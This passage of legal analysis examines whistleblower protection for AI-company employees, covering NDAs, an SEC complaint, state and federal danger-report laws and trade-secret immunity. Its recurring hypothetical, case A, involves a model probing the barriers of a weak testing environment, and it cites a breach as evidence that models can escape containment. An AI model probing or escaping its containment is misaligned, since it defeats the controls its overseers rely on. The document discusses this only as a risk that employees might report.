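As worded, the first principle would cover exclusion from tender offers as well as cancelled units. More importantly, all four principles apply to concerns about risk, even if no one has broken a law. An employee who thinks a testing environment is too weak to contain a model would not have to find a law that forbids it.

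The fourth principle is the most controversial, because it would let employees reveal information that their contracts require them to keep secret. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* places two limits on it: people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and once a company has an adequate anonymous process, they should use that first. But the letter doesn't specify who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed. A company and a worried employee would often disagree, and under the letter's terms the employee would in practice decide first.

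The Decoder noted that OpenAI already had an anonymous integrity hotline and had recently formed a Safety and Security Committee. These didn't meet the second principle, because a hotline that reaches only the company is little use to someone who thinks its leaders are the problem, and Altman sat on the committee.

### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024 one or more anonymous whistleblowers turned to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices US financial markets. Their lawyers' letter, dated July 1, referred to a formal complaint, and The Washington Post (2024) published the story on July 13. The whistleblowers used securities law because an SEC rule forbids companies to hinder reports of possible securities violations to the agency.

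Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from the whistleblowers' law firm, lists four alleged violations. The firm said that OpenAI's nondisparagement clauses had no exception for reports to the SEC, and that employees needed the company's consent to give confidential information to federal authorities, had to keep the agreements secret, and had to give up the financial rewards Congress created for whistleblowers.

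The exit agreement that Vox published supports some of these allegations more than others. It required employees to get consent from OpenAI's chief operating officer before disclosing confidential information, and to keep the agreement's terms secret. But another paragraph allowed them to give information to any federal or state agency. Employees also had to waive money recovered when an agency pursued a claim on their behalf, though it is unclear whether this would include whistleblower rewards, which the SEC pays from its own fund. The complaint also covered OpenAI's employment agreements, which may have been more restrictive.

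The whistleblowers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract that contained an NDA, fine the company for each improper one, and make it tell past and current employees about their right to report. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed nondisparagement terms from its departure process. Removing those terms addressed restrictions on criticism, but much of the complaint was about confidentiality and whistleblower rewards.

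Senator Chuck Grassley, a longtime advocate of whistleblower protection, wrote to Altman on August 1. He asked for the revised agreements and for records of every request employees had made since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, including whether OpenAI had allowed it (Grassley, 2024). Even a low number of requests could have been a bad sign, because employees who needed permission to report their employer might never have asked.

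Even complete success would have done little to protect most people who report legal but dangerous practices. The SEC can protect someone who tells it that a company has misled investors, perhaps about a broken safety pledge, but it has no general power to protect someone who tells the public that a chatbot feature endangers minors.

### What companies have promised since 2024

In October 2024 OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, which provides for an anonymous hotline and forbids retaliation against employees who report in good faith. Because the policy is public, outsiders can compare the company's conduct with its rules, and employees can read the rules before they have a problem.

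Anthropic had also used nondisparagement terms in some severance agreements. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, acknowledged this in July 2024 on the online forum LessWrong, and said some of the agreements had been unclear about whether people could mention the terms. He wrote that the company had started removing the terms in June and would not enforce old ones against anyone who raised safety concerns.

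Anthropic extended this promise in October 2024 in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its voluntary safety commitments. It promised that no nondisparagement clause would stop people from publicly raising safety concerns or from revealing that the clause existed. This protects AI employees much more than California's carve-out does, because a safety concern doesn't have to involve anything illegal. But the promise covers criticism and does not free anyone to publish confidential information.

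In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI was the only one of seven leading developers to have published its full whistleblowing policy. A campaign that summer urged the others to publish theirs. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to give certain employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers, but a company can have such a channel without publishing its policy.

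An unpublished policy may be generous, but nobody outside the company can check whether it protects former employees, reports to the press, or reports about practices that are dangerous but legal. A safety whistleblower is most likely to need protection in these cases.

Published promises can still be hard to enforce. In California, a workplace policy sometimes counts as part of an employee's contract, but the employer can usually change it. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the state's supreme court held that a company could end an open-ended job security policy after a reasonable time, as long as it gave reasonable notice and didn't interfere with vested benefits. An AI company could probably withdraw a promise about future safety reports on the same terms. An employee who had relied on the promise would have a stronger claim, but would still have to prove that the company punished them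 for speaking.

Former employees are in a weaker position, because a workplace policy may not be part of any contract they have with the company. So far, bad publicity has protected them more than the law has. Within a week of Piper's story, OpenAI reversed a practice dating from 2019, before any court or agency had ruled on it. But publicity protects them only if someone can afford to speak first, as Kokotajlo did at the risk of most of his wealth.

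A company could make its promise reliable by writing it into the equity agreement. It could give unit holders the right to join every tender offer on equal terms, whatever they have said about the company, and agree not to change that right without their consent. If the company then excluded a former employee, that person could sue for breach of contract.

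## Do older whistleblower laws cover dangers that break no law?

Some do, but not the law that covers most employees of the leading AI companies. California's main whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects only reports of suspected violations of law. Other laws protect federal employees, railroad workers, and private-sector employees in New York and Illinois who report a serious danger without naming a law that forbids it. Suppose two engineers at the same company, one in San Francisco and one in New York, find the same flaw in a safety test and lose their jobs for telling a manager. The New Yorker may have a claim under that state's general whistleblower law, while the Californian has none under section 1102.5.

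### California's section 1102.5

Section 1102.5 strongly protects employees who suspect a violation. Under the text on FindLaw, a legal reference site, an employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses a violation of a federal, state or local statute or regulation. The employer may not retaliate against people it suspects of reporting, or against someone whose relative reported. An employer that retaliates can owe the employee a penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation, plus other remedies and attorney's fees.

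None of this helps an employee who reports something dangerous but legal. As LawAI points out, even someone who warns the government that a newly released model can help people make bioweapons isn't covered unless the company broke some law.

California protects reports of one kind of lawful danger, unsafe working conditions. A workplace notice from California State University, Dominguez Hills lists these conditions alongside violations of law, but only "with reference to employee safety or health." An engineer who reports that a server room might injure staff is therefore better protected than one who reports that a chatbot might injure customers.

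Section 1102.5 also forbids any "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevents employees from reporting violations. A draft of SB 53, California's AI safety law, had the same wording, which LawAI thought probably wouldn't cover an NDA that an employee signs individually. The same argument would apply to section 1102.5. The section also doesn't stop employers from acting against employees who breach the confidentiality of trade secrets.

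### Dismissal that violates public policy

California courts also let employees sue over a dismissal that violates a fundamental public policy, an exception to the rule that employers can fire people without giving a reason. But employees have to tie their claim to a constitutional provision, a statute, or a regulation that carries out a statute. This requirement applies even to claims about protecting the public from dangerous products, although the California Supreme Court's majority in *Green v. Ralee Engineering Co.* (1998) repeated an earlier statement that no policy is more fundamental than protecting citizens' lives and property.

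Richard Green had been an inspector at Ralee, an aircraft parts maker, since 1968. Starting in 1990, he complained to supervisors and the company's president that Ralee was shipping parts that had failed inspection. According to Green, the company fixed the problem for one customer, Northrop, but kept sending defective parts to Boeing. In March 1991 Ralee closed the night shift, citing fewer orders, and dismissed him while keeping some less experienced inspectors.

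Ralee argued that no statute specifically prohibited what it had done. Federal aviation regulations required manufacturers such as Boeing to set up inspection systems, and it wasn't clear that a supplier could violate them. The court let Green's claim proceed anyway. Congress had passed the Federal Aviation Act to make flying safe, the regulations served that purpose, and shipping parts that had failed inspection undermined it. Green had to prove only that he had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

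Green therefore had to point to rules showing that lawmakers had addressed this particular danger, but he didn't have to show that Ralee had clearly broken one. Few such rules exist for AI. No US agency has an inspection regime for AI models like the one for aircraft, so an employee who reports a weak testing environment has little law to base the complaint on. New state laws provide some basis, such as SB 53's rules on catastrophic risk.

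A company's own safety policy is a poor substitute for a law or regulation. The California Supreme Court distinguished Green's case from earlier ones in which employees had complained only about breaches of internal rules. Ralee's inspections were also internal procedures, but they were part of a system that Congress and the Federal Aviation Administration had created. An AI developer that skips a test it adopted voluntarily is more like the employers who won the earlier cases than like Ralee.

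Ralee also objected that employers can't know every detail of federal regulations. The court answered that no reasonable parts manufacturer could read these regulations and feel free to supply defective parts. An AI company could make the same objection more persuasively, because it would usually have had no regulation to read.

### The right to discuss working conditions

The National Labor Relations Act gives many private-sector employees another right to speak. It protects those who act together over pay and working conditions, even if they have no union and their employer has broken no law. Engineers at an AI company can tell a reporter that they are working 80-hour weeks. If they add that the long hours are making safety tests unreliable, the Act may protect that too.

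A complaint about the product alone usually falls outside the Act. In 1953 the US Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets during a labor dispute. The leaflets attacked the quality of the station's programs without mentioning the dispute. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, ruled against two nurses who had reported excessive heat in a nursing home, because they had acted out of concern for the residents, not over their own working conditions. By the same reasoning, the Act wouldn't protect employees who report that a chatbot endangers minors.

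The Act also excludes supervisors, and courts have excluded managers who make company policy, so the head of a safety team probably has no rights under it. For other employees, the Board ruled in *McLaren Macomb* (2023) that employers may not even offer severance agreements with broad confidentiality and nondisparagement terms. In February 2025 the Board's acting general counsel, who decides which cases to prosecute, withdrew a memo that had interpreted the ruling broadly. The withdrawal did not overturn the ruling, but Boards appointed by different presidents often reverse each other. Even a generous reading of the Act would protect discussion of working conditions but not of most product risks.

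### Laws that protect reports of danger

The federal Whistleblower Protection Act protects government employees who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety," even if the danger breaks no law. A government scientist who tests AI models therefore has a protection that a company engineer running the same test lacks. The EPA (2023), the federal environmental regulator, told its staff that federal employees may make lawful disclosures to anyone. However, a disclosure isn't lawful if a statute specifically prohibits it, which could rule out revealing a developer's trade secrets.

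Congress has used similar wording to protect employees of federal contractors, and several leading AI developers have federal contracts. These employees can report a danger to Congress, an inspector general or a manager responsible for investigating misconduct, among others. The contractor can't make them waive this right. The law is less clear about how closely the danger must relate to the government's contract. An employee who warns about a model the company supplies to an agency has a better claim than one who warns about a consumer chatbot.

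New York's whistleblower law is probably the most important state law for AI, because several large developers have offices there. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law used to require both a violation and a danger. In *Bordell v. General Electric* (1996), New York's highest court held that the violation had to be real, so an employee who reasonably but mistakenly suspected one had no protection. Since January 2022, a reasonable belief has been enough, and the employee can report either a violation or a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety." The amended law also covers former employees and many independent contractors. It protects reports to a supervisor or a public body, but not to a newspaper.

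Illinois adopted a similar standard in 2025. According to LawAI, it requires only a "good faith belief" that the employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger. Good faith normally means honesty, so the standard may protect an employee who sincerely holds a belief that a judge considers unreasonable.

New Jersey's Conscientious Employee Protection Act of 1986 protects employees who object to, or refuse to take part in, a practice that they reasonably believe is "incompatible with a clear mandate of public policy" on health, safety, welfare or the environment. Mobil fired a toxicologist after he objected to the amount of benzene, which causes cancer, in gasoline that a subsidiary sold in Japan. In *Mehlman v. Mobil Oil* (1998), the state's supreme court upheld his claim under the act, even though the people at risk were abroad.

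The employee still has to show where the public policy mandate comes from. In *Hitesman v. Bridgeway* (2014), a nurse who had raised concerns about infections at a nursing home relied on a nursing code of ethics and on the home's own statements about conduct and residents' rights. The court held that none of these set a standard of public policy for the employer. An employee of an AI developer would probably have the same trouble relying on a research ethics code or the developer's voluntary safety framework.

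Some federal laws protect reports of danger in a single industry. Bullock and Arnold point out that one protects railroad workers who report "hazardous safety or security conditions." A worker who thinks a stretch of track is unsafe doesn't have to identify a rule that it violates. Another law protects employees of carmakers and their suppliers who report a vehicle defect to the company or the Department of Transportation. That law probably covers an engineer who reports a dangerous flaw in a carmaker's self-driving software. If the flaw were in a chatbot, the engineer would have to rely on a general law, which might not apply.

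### What makes a danger "substantial and specific"

Most of the case law on this phrase comes from claims by federal employees, which the Merit Systems Protection Board hears. Appeals usually go to the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit. State courts interpreting the same words don't have to follow these rulings, but they may well look to them for guidance.

In 2003 Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, told The Washington Post that her force had too few officers to protect the public in the areas it patrolled. The Interior Department put her on leave three days after the article appeared and later fired her. The Merit Systems Protection Board rejected her whistleblower claim because reasonable people could disagree about police budgets.

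The Federal Circuit majority in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008) held that the Board had used the wrong test. An employee can disagree with a policy and also reveal a danger that results from it. The judges set out three factors for deciding whether the danger qualifies: how likely the harm is, how soon it could happen, and how serious it would be. Likelihood and timing determine whether the danger is specific, and seriousness determines whether it is substantial.

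The Board ruled against Chambers again, and she appealed again. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), the Federal Circuit held that one of her statements was protected. She had said that traffic accidents were increasing on the Baltimore-Washington Parkway, which often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four. The statement identified a place, a cause and a harm that had already occurred. The court did not protect her disclosure that she had requested another $8 million, because the figure by itself revealed no danger. In January 2011 the Board ordered the department to reinstate her, more than six years after it had fired her.

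Vaughn Standley, an engineer at the Department of Energy, had less success. He had urged his supervisor to keep a program for satellite sensors that detect nuclear explosions, and he claimed that the department denied him a promotion for this. The Board found that he hadn't shown how much harm canceling the program might cause or how likely that harm was, and that he had described only "a possibility occurring at an undefined point in the future." The Federal Circuit saw no error in this finding in *Standley v. Merit Systems Protection Board* (2017). Standley hadn't challenged the finding on appeal, and the decision doesn't bind later panels, so it is weaker authority than Chambers's case. But many warnings about advanced AI would be open to the same criticism.

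A prediction can still qualify if it is concrete enough. In its 2010 ruling, the Federal Circuit cited a case in which the Board protected an Army body-armor designer's warning that mines in the field were far more powerful than the ones he'd been told to design for. An employee at an AI company might similarly warn that a testing environment built for last year's models can't contain a much more capable one.

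### Why the standard is awkward for AI

Under the federal test, a low likelihood makes a danger less specific, and greater severity doesn't make up for it. A practice with a 90% chance of killing one person is therefore easier to report than one with a one-in-1,000 chance of killing 100,000, even though the second would kill 100 people on average and the first fewer than one. In *Etzel v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), the Federal Circuit accepted that lead poisoning does substantial harm to children but held that this did not make a general warning about it more specific.

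Lawmakers could instead tell courts to weigh likelihood and severity together. Courts already do something similar in negligence cases, where even a small chance of a terrible accident can justify expensive precautions. But if the possible harm is large enough, almost any made-up probability will seem to justify a report. A sensible statute would therefore require some evidence for the estimate, such as a test result or an earlier near miss, without requiring the harm to be probable.

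Disagreement among experts creates another problem. Federal judges decide whether a belief was reasonable by imagining a disinterested observer who knows the same facts. In the 2010 Chambers ruling, the test was whether such an observer "could" reasonably conclude that the facts showed wrongdoing or danger as the statute defines it, while in Etzel's case it was whether the observer "would." The difference may not have mattered to either result, but it could matter a great deal for AI. If half of the relevant experts think a model is dangerous, an observer could reasonably agree with them, but it is hard to say that one would. A law meant to cover AI should therefore use "could." New Jersey's case law poses a similar problem, because the court in *Mehlman* wrote of protecting employees who object to "indisputably dangerous" conduct, and very little about AI risk is indisputable.

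The timing factor most disadvantages people worried about future systems, because they can seldom say when the harm will come. An earlier warning gives a company or government more time to act, but the law is less likely to protect it. Bullock and Arnold expect that the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that uses the "substantial and specific" standard, would probably not protect reports of highly speculative future harms.

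An employee can reduce this problem by reporting something the company is already doing. Richard Herman, a psychologist at a federal prison camp, warned that the camp had only an informal agreement to use a nearby hospital's room for suicidal inmates. He lost his case in the Federal Circuit, *Richard D. Herman v. Dep't of Just* (1999), partly because the danger he described depended on someone "dropping the ball." A report that an AI company has no written procedure for stopping a dangerous test might fail for the same reason. A report that staff ignored an alert last week and let the test continue would be much stronger, even if both reports were about the same feared accident.

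### Employers' objections

Employers can fairly object that "substantial and specific danger" is vague. In Chambers's case, the two members of the Board disagreed about whether any of her statements qualified. The judges in Etzel's case expressly declined to say exactly how specific a warning must be.

Vagueness matters less in a whistleblower law than in a law that tells companies how to build their products. Bullock and Arnold note that an employer can comply with the federal bill simply by not retaliating. If a company isn't sure whether a report qualifies for protection, it can leave the employee alone and still release the product.

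That choice is harder when the employee really is bad at the job. The Interior Department also accused Chambers of ignoring instructions and bypassing the chain of command, and the courts upheld those charges. But the department had not disciplined her for these incidents until after she spoke to the reporter and a congressional staffer. Under federal law, the employer wins such a case if it proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure.

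Vagueness about which dangers a law covers may well hurt employees more than employers. An employer can ask its lawyers before deciding whether to fire someone, and can usually afford to lose in court. The employee has to decide whether to report a danger without knowing whether a judge will later rule that the law covers it.

Employers also worry that people who lose an argument about strategy will present their disagreement as a safety report. Federal law limits this by excluding communications about lawful policy decisions, unless the employee reasonably believes they reveal something the statute covers, such as a violation or a substantial and specific danger. Ruth Etzel, a pediatrician who directed the EPA's children's health office, said on television that the government did not intend to seriously reduce children's exposure to lead and that "our kids will continue to be poisoned."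 The judges in her case treated this as general criticism of the agency's priorities because she had not identified a specific measure it should have taken or a specific flaw in its plan. An AI employee who says only that the company puts products ahead of safety would probably lose too.

If anything, Etzel's case suggests that courts apply the standard too strictly, because she was an expert describing a harm that was already happening to an identifiable group. But she revealed almost nothing that would help anyone fix it, and a whistleblower law meant to uncover hidden hazards can reasonably require more detail. An AI employee, however, may have to disclose confidential information to provide that detail.

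The last common objection is that a broader standard would bring too many lawsuits, but there is little good evidence either way. New Jersey has had its law for four decades, and New York and Illinois have since widened theirs, so lawmakers there evidently didn't think the burden would be intolerable. Their decisions don't show how many weak claims employers have had to settle, though. Private companies may also face larger costs than federal agencies do, because New York allows jury trials and, for willful violations, punitive damages.

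Some weak claims do end early. The Board dismissed Herman's claim without an evidentiary hearing and Standley's for lack of jurisdiction. California lawmakers considered a related objection in 2020, when they let employees who win under section 1102.5 recover attorney's fees. Critics warned that this would encourage employees to sue instead of resolving disputes, but according to *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), the law firm Seyfarth Shaw's guide for employers, the legislature was not convinced.

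### Cases A and B under the danger standard

The employee in case A, who thinks a testing environment is too weak to contain a model, has a reasonable chance of protection under a law like New York's. The Senate committee that wrote the original federal standard in 1978 gave the example of a nuclear engineer who reports that a reactor's cooling system is inadequate. Reporting a specific flaw in a specific testing environment is similar. If the company plans to run the test next week, the danger is also near. Employees at other developers can now cite the Hugging Face breach as evidence that such an escape is likely enough to matter.

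It may be harder to show a danger to "public health or safety." A model that gets into another company's computers may injure nobody. In *Remba v. Federation Employment and Guidance Service* (1990), New York's highest court held that fraudulent billing was not the kind of danger section 740 covered. A judge could treat a computer intrusion as a similar financial or property harm. The employee should therefore explain what the model might reach, such as hospital records that doctors rely on or controls for a power grid. An employee who knows only that the barriers are weak may not be able to explain that.

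Case B, where an employee thinks a lawful chatbot feature endangers minors, fits the standard better. If internal data show that teenagers who use the feature harm themselves more often, the employee can identify the feature, the group at risk and an injury that has already occurred, much as Chambers did with the parkway. The company could reply that teenagers who are already troubled are more likely to use the feature. That possibility would be a good reason to investigate, but the employee needs only a reasonable belief that the feature is contributing to the harm. Relevant expertise would help the employee, as it helped Chambers.

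Under New York's law, this employee could also take the data directly to the state's attorney general, before the company had a chance to restrict access to it. People who want protection for a report to a public body must normally make a good-faith effort to notify their employer first, but they don't have to if the practice could reasonably be expected to endanger the welfare of a minor.

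## When does trade-secret law allow a safety disclosure?

Federal law gives employees immunity for revealing trade secrets only when they are reporting a suspected violation of law. An employee who wants to report a danger that breaks no law has to either rely on an uncertain exception for public health and safety or leave trade secrets out of the warning.

### Why safety information can be a trade secret

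AI companies can usually show that they take reasonable steps to keep information secret, because they restrict access and have employees sign NDAs. Whether secrecy gives the information economic value depends on the information.

Training methods are the clearest example of an AI trade secret, because a competitor could copy them and save months of work. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition* (1995), an influential summary of US law by judges, lawyers and scholars, lists methods, computer programs and compilations of data as possible secrets. A secret only has to give its owner a "more than trivial" advantage. Unreleased capabilities can qualify too, because a company doesn't have to be using the information yet, and the secret can be short-lived.

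Evaluation results can qualify as "negative" information, or knowledge of what doesn't work. A test showing that a safeguard fails could save a competitor the cost of building the same safeguard. But the value has to come from what others could do with the information, so a result that a company wants to hide only because it is embarrassing isn't a trade secret. According to the Digital Media Law Project's *Publishing Trade Secrets*, a company ordinarily can't stop people from publishing embarrassing information that is not secret or economically valuable. A full report on how a model escaped containment would be useful to competitors, so it is more likely to be a trade secret than the bare fact that the model failed the test, which is mostly embarrassing.

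Engineers may also keep using their general skills. Maxwell Pritt, a lawyer, quotes a judge who held that even valuable negative information (knowledge of what doesn't work) is free to use if it becomes part of "the engineer's general skills, talents and abilities" or appears in the literature. A researcher could therefore use published work to explain why a certain type of testing environment tends to leak.

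### Why a void NDA doesn't end the risk

The American Law Institute treats misuse of a trade secret as a separate wrong from breach of contract. The company has to prove that the information was a trade secret and that the employee disclosed it in breach of a duty of confidence. This duty can arise without a valid contract if the employee knew, or should have known, that the company was sharing the information in confidence. An employee who needs special permission to open a test report will struggle to argue that they had no reason to know this.

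Employers own the trade secrets that employees develop as part of their assigned work, so a researcher who designed a safety test can't treat the results as their own. California's Silenced No More Act lets employers protect trade secrets, so it doesn't change this when the danger comes from a legal practice. A company can sue for damages and ask a court to forbid the disclosure, sometimes before the employee has told anyone.

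### The federal immunity

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 let companies sue over stolen trade secrets under federal law. It also created an immunity for whistleblowers, now section 1833(b) of title 18 of the US Code. An individual who meets the section's conditions is not civilly or criminally liable under any federal or state trade secret law (U.S. Government Publishing Office, *Exceptions to prohibitions*).

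The employee must make the disclosure in confidence. Sending a test report privately to an investigator would normally count, but posting it online and alerting the investigator would not.

The disclosure must go to a federal, state or local government official, or to an attorney. The employee may reach the official "directly or indirectly." Reporters, independent researchers, nonprofit evaluators and, most likely, foreign regulators don't qualify as recipients.

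The disclosure must also be "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law" (U.S. Government Publishing Office text). "Suspected" means the employee doesn't have to be right. "Investigating" lets an employee show files to a lawyer to find out whether a practice is illegal. "Solely" could cause trouble for someone who reports possible fraud and also hopes to delay a dangerous release, since the company could argue that the report had a second purpose.

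A separate provision allows someone to disclose trade secrets in court documents filed under seal, meaning the public can't read them. It doesn't require a suspected violation, but it helps only someone who is already in a lawsuit or similar proceeding.

Employers have to mention the immunity in any contract with an employee about trade secrets or confidential information. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §1833*, an employer that doesn't do so can't collect extra damages or attorney's fees from that employee. Contractors and consultants count as employees for this purpose. The immunity does not excuse accessing files without authorization. It also applies only to trade secret law, so a company can still try to sue for breach of contract or for conversion (wrongfully taking someone's property).

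### Case A and the missing violation

In case A, the employee thinks a testing environment is too weak to contain a model. Suppose they send the state attorney general the environment's design and a log of the model probing its barriers. The attorney general is a government official and the disclosure is in confidence, but the immunity doesn't apply because the employee doesn't suspect a violation of law. The company could sue even if no competitor ever saw the files.

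The employee is somewhat safer with a lawyer. If they suspect that some law forbids the weak barriers, they can show the lawyer the files while the two of them look into it. But if the lawyer finds no such law, the employee can no longer count on the immunity when sending the same files to the attorney general.

Now suppose the state requires developers to test models with hacking abilities only in environments that meet a certain standard. If the employee sends the same files to the same official, the immunity applies, because the employee now suspects a violation. A statute that only required companies to follow their own published safety procedures could have the same effect if this company had published a promise of stronger barriers. Lawmakers can therefore widen the immunity by making a dangerous practice illegal, without amending trade secret law.

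A law that protects reports of danger, such as New York's section 740, forbids the company to fire the employee for reporting the weak barriers but doesn't make the barriers unlawful, so the original report still falls outside the federal immunity. If the company fires the employee anyway, the firing is a suspected violation of law, and the employee can then show the secret to a lawyer and use it in a sealed court filing. But by then they have already taken the risk of reporting and lost their job.

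### Taking documents

The immunity covers disclosing a trade secret but doesn't mention copying or removing the documents that contain it. *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), a case in the federal district court in Massachusetts, shows how much this can matter. Timothy Loftus was a director at Unum, an insurance company. In September 2016, days after the company's lawyers interviewed him about its claims practices, security cameras recorded him leaving the office with two boxes and a briefcase, and later with a shopping bag full of documents. He also took his work laptop, which he eventually returned. He gave the documents to his lawyer, and Unum sued him for misuse of trade secrets and for conversion.

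Loftus asked Judge Timothy Hillman to dismiss the lawsuit because of the immunity. Hillman refused because nobody had yet established what Loftus had taken, whether all of it had gone to his lawyer, or whether he had any other use for it. It was also unclear what violation Loftus suspected. Hillman then ordered Loftus and his lawyer to hand the documents to the court by the next day, destroy all copies, and give nothing to anyone else without the court's permission. He based this order on the conversion claim alone, so it didn't depend on whether the immunity applied.

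Peter Menell, a law professor whose work inspired the immunity, criticized the ruling in *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). He argued that Congress wanted to spare whistleblowers the lawsuit itself as well as damages. He thinks that if an employee swears they gave documents only to a lawyer or an official to investigate a violation, the company should need concrete evidence to the contrary before it can continue the suit.

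Menell is probably right about what Congress wanted, but the statute doesn't spell out this procedure. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case normally has to assume that the company's allegations are true. The law firm Foley & Lardner's *Defend Trade Secrets Act Immunization for Whistleblowers* suggests that Loftus might have done better by first filing an answer with his own account of the facts. In a later case, Argos v. Young, the court also declined to apply the immunity at the start. According to Mondaq's *Defend Trade Secrets Act Update*, the company had alleged that much of what the employee took was unrelated to his whistleblower lawsuit.

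Charles Erhart, an internal auditor at the San Diego bank BofI, did better under a different rule. He reported suspected wrongdoing to federal regulators and gave them documents. He also emailed a spreadsheet of customers' Social Security numbers to his mother for safekeeping. After he sued the bank for retaliation, it sued him for breach of his confidentiality agreement, conversion and several other wrongs. None of these was a trade secret claim, so the federal immunity did not protect him.

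In *Erhart v. Bofi Holding Inc* (2017), Judge Cynthia Bashant of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California accepted that public policy can override a confidentiality agreement. Viewing the evidence in Erhart's favor, she held that the bank couldn't enforce the agreement against his reports to regulators. To justify taking documents, he would have to show that removing them was "reasonably necessary" to support his allegations. She borrowed this test from a case in which an employee had copied nearly 11 gigabytes of files after looking only at their names, which the appeals court considered far too much. Erhart said he had chosen each document because it related to a specific allegation. Bashant left a jury to decide whether that was true, and whether he had sent a spreadsheet to his mother because he reasonably feared that the bank would destroy evidence.

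An AI employee who copies one test log is therefore in a much better position than one who downloads a whole team's folder. But Erhart's defense also depended on whistleblower statutes, most of which concern violations of law. An employee with evidence of a dangerous but lawful practice would need a statute that protects reports of danger.

Judge Bashant thought that if a law lets an employee give information to the government, the employer can't sue the employee in tort for doing so. If she is right, a New York employee who properly reports a substantial and specific danger under section 740 should also be safe from a trade secret lawsuit over the report. New York courts don't have to follow her reasoning, but if they don't, a company that is barred from firing a whistleblower could still ruin them with a lawsuit.

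### Telling the press

Neither the immunity nor Bashant's ruling protects an employee who gives secrets to a reporter. Bashant relied on *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), in which a federal appeals court held that a law protecting reports of corporate fraud does not cover leaks to the media. She concluded that the other whistleblower laws Erhart had invoked do not cover such leaks either.

A journalist who publishes a trade secret may have more legal protection than the employee who disclosed it. The Digital Media Law Project notes that the First Amendment may protect someone who publishes a genuine trade secret from having to take it down or pay damages. An employee who accepted a duty of confidence will have a harder time making that argument. Companies bring trade secrecy claims against both groups, and *From Trade Secrecy to Seclusion* (Graves and Katyal, 2021) treats cases involving journalists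 and whistleblowers as part of an "alarming extension" of trade secrecy.

### The exception for public health and safety

The most promising rule for case A is in a comment on section 40 of the Restatement. The comment calls the law on disclosures not made for commercial gain "unclear." A former employee who publishes secrets in revenge for being fired is liable. But the American Law Institute expects courts to recognize a privilege (a legal excuse) for disclosing information that is "relevant to public health or safety." The comment lists crimes separately, so the danger doesn't have to be illegal.

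Whether the privilege applies depends on the circumstances, including the nature of the information, the purpose of the disclosure, and how the person got the information. The employee in case A has a fairly good claim on all three, because the log concerns safety, the employee wants to prevent a break-in, and they saw the log while doing their job. Their claim would be stronger if they told only an official who can keep the secret.

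The Restatement isn't binding law, and the comment is only a prediction. Nearly two decades later, Varadarajan (2014) wrote that trade secret law "makes no allowance" for a departing employee who uses proprietary information to disclose public health risks. In the CLS Blue Sky Blog post, Menell says that courts before 2016 recognized a limited public-policy privilege, but that its existence and scope were uncertain. The decisions that Bashant cited in favor of whistleblowers mostly involved fraud against the government. Courts seem to have followed the Restatement when employees suspected illegal conduct, but whether it protects disclosures of lawful dangers is largely untested.

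A company could also argue that Congress has since considered the question and chosen to protect only reports of suspected violations. The employee could answer that the immunity removes liability in one situation without creating it in others. That seems right, but it doesn't help someone who can't risk being the test case. Even a judge who recognizes the privilege might enforce an NDA, because section 40 doesn't govern contract claims.

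Zink argues in *When Trade Secrecy Goes Too Far* that the United States should adopt Europe's precautionary principle, which broadly means acting against a serious risk before it is fully proved. This would suit AI, where a risk may not be proved until it causes an accident. But if any plausible hazard overrode secrecy, companies would have less reason to run risky-looking tests or record the results, and employees would have less to report.

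### Menell's proposal

Menell (2017), in *Tailoring a Public Policy Exception to Trade Secret Protection*, proposed a narrower solution. Companies need NDAs to protect their secrets, but the same agreements can frighten employees out of reporting crimes. Menell proposed letting employees take secrets to a "trusted intermediary," either a government official or a lawyer, who already has a duty to keep them confidential. The government would then learn about the suspected crime without the secrets reaching competitors. Congressional staff read an early draft, and the immunity in the 2016 act follows his proposal.

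Menell wanted to improve law enforcement, so he limited the exception to illegal activity. Much of his argument applies equally to lawful dangers. An official who can keep a secret about fraud can also keep one about a weak testing environment, and the company loses no more from that disclosure. The official could warn other agencies, ask the company to postpone the test, or tell lawmakers that they need a new rule.

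The argument is weaker for lawful dangers in that an official who receives evidence of a crime can usually act on it, whereas a company can ignore a request to postpone a lawful test. More reports would also put more secrets in government files, where someone could steal or leak them. Lawmakers could limit both problems by keeping Menell's requirement of confidentiality and extending the immunity only to substantial and specific dangers. A few more officials would then know a company's secrets, which seems a small burden for a chance to prevent a serious accident.

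### The European rule

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) is broader than the American act. Article 5 requires courts to dismiss a trade secret claim against someone who revealed "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity," provided they acted to protect the general public interest. Since the article lists illegal activity separately, misconduct and wrongdoing presumably include some things that are legal. The article doesn't limit who may receive the information, and it has another exception for freedom of expression, including the freedom of the media.

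A European employee in case A would still have to show misconduct or wrongdoing. If managers had ignored repeated warnings about the barriers, that might well qualify. If everyone had done their best and the barriers were still too weak, the danger would be the same, but it is hard to say who did anything wrong. The article therefore covers more than US law does, but it still requires some fault in someone's conduct. Without one, the employee might have to rely on freedom of expression instead.

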